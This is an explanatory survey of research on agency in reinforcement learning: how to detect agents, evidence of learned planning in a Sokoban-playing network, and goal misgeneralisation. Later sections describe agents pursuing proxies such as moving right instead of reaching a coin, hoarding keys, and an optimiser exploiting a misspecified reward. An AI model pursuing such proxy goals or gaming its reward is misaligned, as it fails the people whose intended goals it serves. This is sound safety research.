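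"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

An engineer can try this on the robot by swapping the wires to its motors, so that the command for right moves it left. The frozen actor fails the test because it still gives the command that used to work, and the robot now reaches the charger only 20% of the time. The actor and its training process pass together, because if the engineer lets PPO training continue, the low rewards make the old commands less likely and the actor eventually learns to reverse them.

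Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. They treat the training process as an agent, but say that a trained policy usually isn't one, because it wouldn't adapt without retraining. Similarly, a thermostat wouldn't change its behaviour if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

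This rule may have exceptions. An actor with memory could pass without retraining if it had learned to notice reversed controls and compensate within an episode. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. By the same reasoning, a frozen actor that reads text could pass if a written notice led it to choose differently.

### The actor and the critic as two agents

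To find agents experimentally, Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as an action or a reward, from the *mechanisms* that determine them. The mechanism of an action is the policy, and the mechanism of a state is how the environment responds to actions. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one responds.

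One of their examples is a mouse that slips on ice and ends up on the side it didn't choose 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse slipped 75% of the time instead, going left would be better, and a mouse that knew this would change its policy. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to respond to the ice. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means of getting the cheese, which it values for its own sake.

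The method generalises this reasoning. A variable is a *utility* if some policy responds to a change in its mechanism even after the experimenter removes all of the variable's effects. A variable is a *decision* if its mechanism responds in this way to a change in a utility's mechanism, but stops responding once the experimenter removes all of the decision's effects.

*Discovering Agents* applies the method to an actor-critic system that takes a single step. The critic outputs Q, a list with a score for each action. The actor sees the scores and chooses an action A, which leads to a state S and then a reward R. In the model, the actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's score for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when that score equals the reward.

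Suppose going left brings a reward of 5, going right brings 1, and the critic's scores are correct. An experimenter then swaps the effects of the two actions.

| Situation | Critic's scores for left and right | Actor's choice | Y | Reward | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 5 and 1 | Left | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After the swap, critic held fixed | 5 and 1 | Left | 5 | 1 | −16 |
| After the swap, critic free to update | 1 and 5 | Right | 5 | 5 | 0 |

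While the critic is fixed, the actor doesn't respond to the swap, because its utility depends only on the critic's scores. Once the critic can update, it corrects its scores, and the actor then changes its choice. The environment therefore affects the critic's policy directly and the actor's policy only through the critic.

Two further changes show why the method finds two agents. If the experimenter changes the actor's utility to −Q(A), the actor switches to the action with the lowest score. It would do so even if Y had no effect on W, so Y is a utility and A is a decision. If the experimenter changes the critic's utility to −(R + 1 − Y)², the critic does best by raising its scores by 1, so W is a utility and Q is a decision. The actor responds to changes in Y, and the critic to changes in W, even when those variables affect nothing else. The actor does not respond to W in this way, nor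 the critic to Y, so the method assigns the two pairs to different agents.

The model fits DDPG, whose actor learns only from the critic's scores. It doesn't fit PPO at λ = 1 with complete episodes, where the critic supplies only a baseline. After the swap, a baseline fixed at 5 would give an advantage of 1 − 5 = −4 for left and 5 − 5 = 0 for right, so the actor would learn to go right even though the critic never changed. Because this actor's training responds directly to reward, it would be a mistake to call the critic's score its utility.

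The model also idealises the critic. Suppose that going left always gives a reward of 5, while going right gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. If the critic correctly scores left at 5 and right at 10, the actor goes right, and W averages −100 because either reward is 10 away from the prediction. If the critic scored right at 0 instead, the actor would go left and W would be 0. A critic that maximised W, taking the actor's response into account, would therefore underrate the better action. Ordinary training does not push the critic towards this, because it fits scores to the actions already taken and ignores how those scores will change the actor's later choices.

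### A misleading one-agent diagram

Researchers use diagrams of decisions and utilities to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. In one common single-agent analysis, the agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether such analysis was reliable, because an apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system gives the wrong answer.

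In that diagram the critic is the only agent, and the actor is part of its surroundings. The path from the critic's scores to its utility W doesn't pass through the state or the reward, so the diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. But after the swap in the example, when both parts were free to learn, the system changed its action and the reward returned to 5. According to *Discovering Agents*, the mistake was to leave out the actor's decision and utility. The correct diagram has two agents, and the single-agent analysis can't capture their joint influence on the reward.

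A related mistake could make a recommendation system look safer than it is. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed training a recommender to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents* points out that if the user model learns from past clicks, it also learns how people react to recommendations. A change in how recommendations affect opinions would then change the predictions and, through them, the recommender's policy. The user model passes this information to the recommender, just as the critic passes information about reward to the actor.

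### Objections to counting two agents

A modeller could also treat the actor and the critic as one agent, with the value estimate as part of the mechanism that produces the action. This is a natural reading of the one-step algorithm, in which the same error trains both parts and only the actor affects the environment. *Discovering Agents* accepts a one-agent diagram too, if it leaves out the critic's scores and both internal utilities. The remaining agent chooses an action to obtain reward, and the analysis correctly shows an incentive to influence the state and the reward. The actor's utility is therefore the critic's score if the modeller includes that score as a variable, and the reward if not.

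Kenton and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a thermometer. A blueprint determines how the thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if they leave out correctness, it becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, so the labels depend on the choice of variables as much as on the system.

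The method can also count too few agents. If a human and a robot share exactly the same utility, it merges them into one. Its proof of correctness excludes such cases and assumes that every agent always responds optimally to any change.

The experiments can also be hard to run, because the experimenter must be able to change each mechanism separately and give the system a chance to learn about the change. This is practical in a simulator, where the experimenter can alter the environment for thousands of episodes and see which policy the training produces. It is much harder to say what would count as informing a frozen network that its motors now run backwards. A frozen network that is judged not to be an agent could still do harm, since it can keep carrying out a policy that training shaped towards a goal.

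### Verdicts on three kinds of actor

The table applies the four tests to a frozen PPO actor such as the robot's, an actor combined with a frozen tree search, as in a trained MuZero, and an actor that is still learning. The verdict on hard-coded tree search comes from Hubinger and colleagues, and those on frozen policies and training come from Kenton and colleagues. The other entries apply the definitions to new cases.

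| Test | Frozen PPO actor | Actor with tree search | Actor still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search over options (Hubinger and colleagues) | No, unless training has produced a search inside the network | Yes, although engineers wrote the search and training supplied only the model and scores it uses | Yes for the training algorithm; for the actor itself, the same answer as when frozen |
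| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline for the robot; probably an agent if it is skilled at a complex task | Probably an agent, if its goal is simpler to state than its rules of behaviour | More like a device while it acts at random, and more like an agent as it improves |
| How well a utility predicts actions (MacDermott and colleagues) | 0.19 out of 0.69 for the robot, with reaching the charger as the utility | Higher than without search, if search makes good actions more consistent | Rises as the actor takes good actions more consistently |
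| Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Usually no | Only if the change reaches the model that the search uses | Yes, for the actor together with its training process |

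## Planning found inside actors that have no explicit planner

A frozen actor counts as a learned optimiser only if training has built a search into its weights. The best-studied candidate is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, trained with a model-free actor-critic algorithm and given neither a search routine nor a model of the game. Two research teams, which share one member, have found what look like plans in its activations, the numbers that pass between its artificial neurons.

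### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The reward is 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step. An actor that rushes to collect the first reward may block the way for the other boxes.

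*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), by Arthur Guez and colleagues, introduced the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) network. Each layer holds a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them mainly from the numbers of neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. The network also carries its numbers over from one move to the next, which gives it a memory. After the last tick, one small output layer (the actor) gives the action probabilities and another (the critic) gives a value estimate. The actor and critic share the rest of the network.

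Guez and colleagues found that DRC solved more levels if it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move. This suggested that the network was using the time to plan, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the activations of a DRC network to find out whether it was planning (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They trained the network for 250 million steps with IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm that corrects for data from slightly outdated copies of the actor. The trained network solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind used in training.

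Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions) and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence what it does. Their definition doesn't require an explicit model of the environment, such as the one MuZero uses.

### Reading future moves from the activations

The first test used linear *probes*, classifiers that score each possible answer with a weighted sum of the network's activations and pick the highest. Researchers train a probe on recorded activations for which they know the right answer. Such a simple formula can't solve Sokoban, so if it predicts the network's future moves, the network has probably worked them out already.

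Bush and colleagues chose to probe for two features of each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each feature can be up, down, left, right or never. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, and had 160 weights.

For most squares the right answer is "never", so accuracy alone would be misleading. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. Averaged over the five answers, probes on the second layer's activations scored 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the player's moves. Probes given only the contents of the square scored 0.25 and 0.23. When probes were also given the eight surrounding squares, the scores for box pushes were 0.95 from the activations and 0.52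 from the board.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves in order. Probes predicted the action one to ten steps ahead only slightly better from the network's activations than from the board. The plan therefore seems to be stored more as directions attached to squares of the board than as an ordered list of moves.

### Watching plans form and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a method called bidirectional search. Several routes often grew at once. In one level, the first route was blocked, and the arrows shifted to a longer one. In another, the network changed which target it planned to use for a box.

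These examples are the paper's main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They are weaker evidence than the probe results, because the researchers picked them and a changing route could have other explanations. In a more systematic test, the researchers held the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes became more accurate at predicting what the player would later do, as would be expected if the network was refining a plan.

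The timing during training also fits the planning interpretation. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies from which probes could read the plan well also solved more levels when given extra time.

### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

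Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

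| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets, so disrupting the short route is sometimes enough. But the probe weights did much better, especially in the third layer. The decoded plan also changed to the long route, which suggests the intervention changed the plan, not just the next move.

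These levels were simple and came from only 25 designs of each type, which the researchers rotated and reflected. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using about 24,000 positions from difficult levels and a DRC network they had trained for 2 billion steps. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the player's action to match in 49% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted any position where at least one alternative direction worked without obviously ruining the level. Changing the planned direction of the player succeeded in only 7% and 21% of cases on the same two measures. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes, and the player's steps follow from that. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually dropped a poor route and found a better one.

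### Walking in circles to gain time

The network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Probe predictions had an F1 score of 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes, so the network tended to circle when its plan was poor. Circling was useful because the score rose faster during it, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60 outside circles.

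Making the player stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also trained new networks that could stand still and were penalised less for it than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the player stood still instead of circling. Training had therefore taught the network to give up a little reward for more time to compute, although no one had designed it to do so.

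### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process through the weights of the 2024 network. It has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. The researchers found 59 that carry the plan. In one of these, for example, a strong activation on a square means that a box there will go right. The process has four parts:

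1. *Starting.* The network activates these channels next to boxes and targets.
2. *Extending.* Some weights copy an activation to the next square in the same direction, and weaker ones make the route turn. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. *Pruning.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Another route can then take its place.
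4. *Choosing.* If two directions compete on the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 plan-carrying channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 58%. Erasing a random 37 of those channels lowered it by 41%, while erasing the 37 channels that don't carry the plan lowered it by only 11%. To test whether negative activations at a wall prune routes through it, they made those activations positive, and the planned route then went through the wall. This result strengthens the case that the network evaluates its plans, which Bush and colleagues had supported mostly with examples.

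The extending weights encode where a push will take a box, and the negative activations mark impossible pushes. The network has therefore learned part of a model of the game, although its training was model-free. Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and extending weights, and most showed the same pattern of competition. In the main network, this pattern was in place after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

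Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers fix a failure. On a family of zigzag levels, the original network failed on every grid larger than 15 by 15 because the activations faded as the route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve these levels up to 25 by 25.

### What scores the plans

If the network chooses between routes, something must determine which one it picks. In MuZero and TD-MPC2, the search uses the critic's estimates by design. DRC outputs the critic's estimate after the last tick and doesn't feed it back into the layers that hold the plan. Planning could still depend on features that the critic also uses, because the actor and critic share these layers.

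In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigns separate values to competing plans. A probe trained on one layer's activations for the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the critic's output. Probes trained on single squares explained between 41% and 79%, and the researchers found no sign that these were detecting the values of different routes. Averaging the activations over the board worked nearly as well as using them all, which suggested that the whole-board probe was in effect counting the squares the player would step on, a number that almost determines the remaining return. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value.

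Taufeeque and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their 2025 analysis, when they had evidence of competing routes and of a mechanism for choosing between them. They likened the strength of an activation to an action value. Targets strengthen the activations along a route, obstacles weaken them, and the mechanism selects the route with the strongest activations.

This internal score differs from the return that the critic learns to predict. The reward includes a penalty for every step, but the activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it grows all routes at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues separated a route's length from how soon it connects by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion.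 The network chose the longer route, which incurs at least 0.6 more in step penalties. When they left three squares to draw on the longer route and two on the shorter one, it chose the shorter.

The researchers think the critic probably obtains its estimate by counting active squares in the channels that hold the plan. If so, the estimate depends on the plan, not the other way around. This remains a conjecture, but there is no evidence so far that the internal planner uses the critic's output, and the two-route experiment suggests that the planner has its own measure of success. A more direct test would change the critic's estimate without altering the plan's channels, and check whether the network changed its route.

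*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) argues that a critic develops an implicit model of the world. The method slightly alters an observed state and records how the value estimate changes. This can show which features of the state affect the critic's estimate. But a critic could respond correctly to such changes without predicting what happens next, and the method doesn't show whether the actor uses what the critic has learned.

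Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present DRC as a real example of a learned optimiser that acts in an environment. The definition of an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. There is a good case that DRC searches, since it extends alternative routes, drops blocked ones and selects among the rest. The case that it explicitly represents an objective is weaker. Its activations represent targets and obstacles, but its preference for short routes comes from the speed at which routes grow and isn't stored anywhere as a goal.

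### How far the finding extends

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks and one puzzle, Sokoban. DRC(3,3), the version with three layers and three ticks, has about 1.3 million weights. Its grid of activations matches the grid of the game, which makes it easier for the network to represent routes and for researchers to find them. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC networks of other sizes, in a DRC network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a ResNet, a common type of network, that plays Sokoban. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

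The ResNet has no memory, so it must recompute its plan at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues probed one in 2024 and could predict future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, but the plan didn't improve over successive steps as DRC's did. A network therefore doesn't need memory to represent a plan, though memory lets it refine one.

Probing is also limited by the choice of probes, because a probe can fail either when the network has no plan or when it stores one in a form the researchers didn't think of. The 2025 analysis relied less on probes, but the researchers still labelled the channels by inspecting them and could not interpret 21 of the 96. They also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. In one simple level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the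 same target.

Researchers have begun to build on these results. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) trained Sokoban networks modelled on DRC with and without memory between steps, to test whether memory lets them plan with fewer layers. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks findings like those of Bush and colleagues into separate claims, apparently as a checklist for AI research agents. The claims include that a local probe can recover the plan and that the network revises a plan when its route is blocked.

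### Learning inside the network's memory

Training can also produce a network that learns during an episode while its weights stay fixed. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), by Jane Wang and colleagues, used A2C and its multi-threaded version, A3C, to train networks with memory. The aim was for each network to acquire its own learning procedure, which would work by updating its activations.

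A simple test is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a version that reproduces some of the group's later analyses. At the start of each episode, the program sets each machine's chance of paying out to a random value between 0 and 1 and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. An actor-critic algorithm trains the network over many episodes. Because the better machine varies between episodes, the network has to try the machines, remember what happened and use the results, rather than store a fixed answer in its weights.

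In this kind of training, the network receives its last action and reward as inputs, so the reward still affects its behaviour after training, unlike in the pole-balancing example, where an engineer could switch the reward off. If its preferred machine stops paying, a network that has learned to use this information should try the other one.

Good play requires more than choosing the machine that has paid best so far. Suppose that two plays remain, that the left machine has paid once in two tries, and that the right one is untested. Each has an estimated 50% chance of paying on the next play. After one play on the right machine, the estimate for it becomes 2/3 if it pays and 1/3 if it doesn't. In the second case it is better to switch to the left machine, so the expected number of payouts is

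0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 1.08.

One more play on the left machine would move its estimate only to 0.6 or 0.4, for an expected total of 1.05. The untested machine is the better choice because the player learns more from playing it. Training on the total reward favours a network that acts on this difference.

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the ideal result of training as a standalone reinforcement learning algorithm. A network trained to the optimum imitates the best possible policy for a player who knows how the machines' chances are drawn, and it does so without further weight updates.

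Whether such a network is an optimiser is disputed. It improves its choices during an episode, as a learning algorithm does, and can adapt to a change in the machines without retraining. But it is also a fixed rule that turns a history of plays into an action, much as a thermostat turns a temperature into a command. In the bandit task, the best action depends only on each machine's wins and losses and the number of plays left. A network could track these numbers and apply a learned rule to them without comparing the predicted results of different actions, in which case it would have learned a form of control but not search.

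As with the robot in the corridor, the choices alone can't settle the matter. Researchers would have to examine the activations, as they have done for DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues also distinguish this general kind of learning from pursuing a goal in an environment. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can fit a straight-line formula to examples in their input, and are therefore optimisers that reduce the fitting error. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that this isn't agentic behaviour. The bandit network falls between the two cases. It acts and collects rewards, but its success at the task doesn't show that it compares possible futures.

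## When actor, critic and reward disagree about the goal

An actor can become highly skilled and still pursue something other than what it is rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally in deep reinforcement learning. They also found that the same agent's actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

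### A coin that never moved

Langosco and colleagues' main experiment uses CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games, which have randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The researchers changed the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

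The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout, but in training, going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. They also estimated how often a player who couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it a little less often than this estimate, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

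### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues say that *goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it keeps its skills but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. An agent that falls into a pit in a new level shows a failure of capability instead. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward function, which earns the agent a high score. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on the same reward used to train it.

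Langosco and colleagues say a policy misgeneralises if its reward is low and it counts, on average, as an agent rather than a device on the test by Orseau and colleagues. They checked this on simulated paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of an agent was above 99.9% for a path leading straight to the goal's former location, and about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered at random. The definition covers only behaviour, and they don't claim to have found a learned optimiser.

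They name two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the skills to carry over to new situations, and there must be a *proxy*, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. They think almost every real-world problem meets both conditions. Which goal the agent learns then depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm. A proxy is more likely to be learned if it is easier to recognise or if the agent achieves it more often.

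### The critic's estimates and the permeable wall

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's outputs. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The researchers also mapped how strongly the critic's output depended on each pixel. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence, because such maps are hard to interpret, and the coin did stand out in some of them.

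An actor that heads for the wall and one that keeps moving right behave identically as long as the wall is solid, so the researchers made it permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor's proxy for the coin was moving right, while the critic's was the wall.

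### How one reward can produce two proxies

The actor and the critic learned from the same reward but had to learn different things. In this agent, each was a small network on top of shared image-processing layers.

The critic has to predict the return, which depends on how far the agent has got. Suppose a level has two dangerous gaps and the agent clears each 80% of the time. Without discounting, the correct value is 6.4 at the start, 8 between the gaps and 10 after the second. To predict these values, the critic needs signs of progress, and a wall that stands beside the coin in every training level is an excellent one. The actor only has to choose the better action, which in this simplified level is always to go right. It can learn this without telling one place from another, so the wall is of little use to it.

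Neither the actor nor the critic was trained on what lies beyond the wall, because every successful episode ended at the coin. The actor's choices and the critic's estimates there are both extrapolated from the training levels.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) support the idea that the actor and critic need different information. In one of their examples, an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs to know only whether the present part is defective, but the return also depends on how many parts are still to come. They then trained PPO on Procgen games with separate networks for the actor and the critic. The table shows how the information in each network's internal features differed from that in a shared network.

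| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

A critic that relies on details of the training levels could easily learn to use a feature like the end wall. But these measurements are of information rather than goals. The CoinRun actor and critic shared their main layers, so they could differ only in how the small networks on top used the same features.

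### Did the actor learn to optimise the critic?

Langosco and colleagues describe the actor in methods like PPO as learning to optimise the critic's value function, and they treat the result at the wall as a failure to do so. This describes DDPG's training better than PPO's, because PPO's actor also learns from the rewards it has collected. How much it learns from each depends on γ and λ, which here were 0.999 and 0.95. With these settings, a reward 20 steps after an action's immediate reward has a weight of about 0.35 in that action's advantage estimate, and a reward 100 steps after it has a weight of about 0.005. The rest of the signal comes through the critic's estimates for the states in between.

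So the description is partly right. The actor learned mostly from the reward when it was near the coin, and farther away it learned mostly from whether its actions led to states that the critic rated more highly than expected. Both signals reinforced going right. The actor couldn't learn from either signal to stop where the critic's estimate was highest, because training episodes ended there.

If the critic's estimate is 9 just before the wall and 5 beyond it, a system that uses its critic to judge each next step will stay at the wall. A trained PPO actor runs without its critic and continues the behaviour that training reinforced. The wall test therefore shows that this actor was not maximising the critic's estimates when it acted, though the critic may still have helped to create the habit of going right.

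A critic can affect a PPO actor even when it serves only as a baseline. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) describes an easy and a hard environment that the critic cannot distinguish and that come up equally often. Three actions bring rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the easy environment, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. If the actor tries all three equally often, the correct baseline is 0.8 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, but the critic can only give the average, 0.5. The worst action in the easy environment then becomes more likely because its reward is above the baseline, while the best action in the hard environment becomes less likely because its reward is below it.

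These mistakes cancel on average for a fixed actor, but in practice each update changes the actor and therefore which actions it tries next. Liu and colleagues prove that in their simple model the actor always reaches the best policy eventually, but it can take a very different path. When they gave only the critic an index number for each level, the combined score on unseen levels of the 16 Procgen games rose by 40.8% with the better of two designs. They measured how well the actors performed but did not measure which goals the actors had learned.

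*Policy-value concordance for deep actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithms* (Buro, 2024) proposes training the actor to favour actions in the order of the critic's estimates, with the aim of learning from less data. In CoinRun, closer agreement between actor and critic might only have replaced one proxy with another, by producing an actor that stops at the wall.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the wall test since mid-2024. The closest studies, by Garcin and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, do not test whether an actor and its critic favour different goals. The direct evidence for such a disagreement still comes mainly from one game and one network design.

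### Mazes, colours and random seeds

There is much more evidence that actors learn proxies. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position during training within a small region around the corner helped only a little, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

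They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced this behaviour to a more specific cause than a general preference for colour over shape. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, including 100 that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these 100 preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

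This happens because the agents receive images as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. Agents that happen to use the green channel tend to go for green objects. On black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and this choice explained 56% of the variation in their preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one, a skilled agent, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The same training procedure can therefore produce equally capable agents with different preferences in new situations.

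Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in these preferences. They trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects with a certain colour and shape, some with one goal and others with two in sequence. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. For each agent, they calculated one score per object. These scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this.

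Shape influenced these agents more than colour, although the yellow gem result had seemed to show the opposite. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. When both goals had the same colour, for instance, the agents came to value that colour more and learned less about the new shape. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a small model of how each stage of training changes the appeal of each colour and shape. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, although they argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this. Their scores summarise the agents' choices and don't measure anything about the critics.

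Behavioural tests show which objects an agent prefers but not how its network arrives at the choice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention that Turner and colleagues examined a similar conflict in 2023, between an object and a location in a maze. Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions that ends in an action. In a small grid world where the goal and a strip of lava never moved during training, the tree showed that the policy worked for that layout but had not learned to reach the goal in general. A reader can see this in the tree without guessing which test would expose it.

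### Treating value as reward

In a further experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It had learned to pursue the keys themselves, which were useful only for opening chests.

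Designers can make the same mistake in the reward itself. A key has no reward of its own but a high value, because it leads to reward later. If a reward function pays for such states, an optimiser may stay in them and never finish the task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how severe this can be in an example with three states:

1. The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
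2. The *intermediate state* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. The *final state* has a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

In the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses the same example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12, per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

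Suppose the designers regard the intermediate state as progress and give it a reward of 1.5. Under this reward, moving on earns (20 + 1.5)/17, or about 1.26 per step, and staying earns 1.5. The optimiser therefore stays, which earns the lowest possible true reward. Staying becomes the best policy under the designers' reward once the intermediate state's reward exceeds 1.25, a sixteenth of the final state's reward. If leaving the common state were harder, with ε = 1/30, a reward above about 0.65 would be enough.

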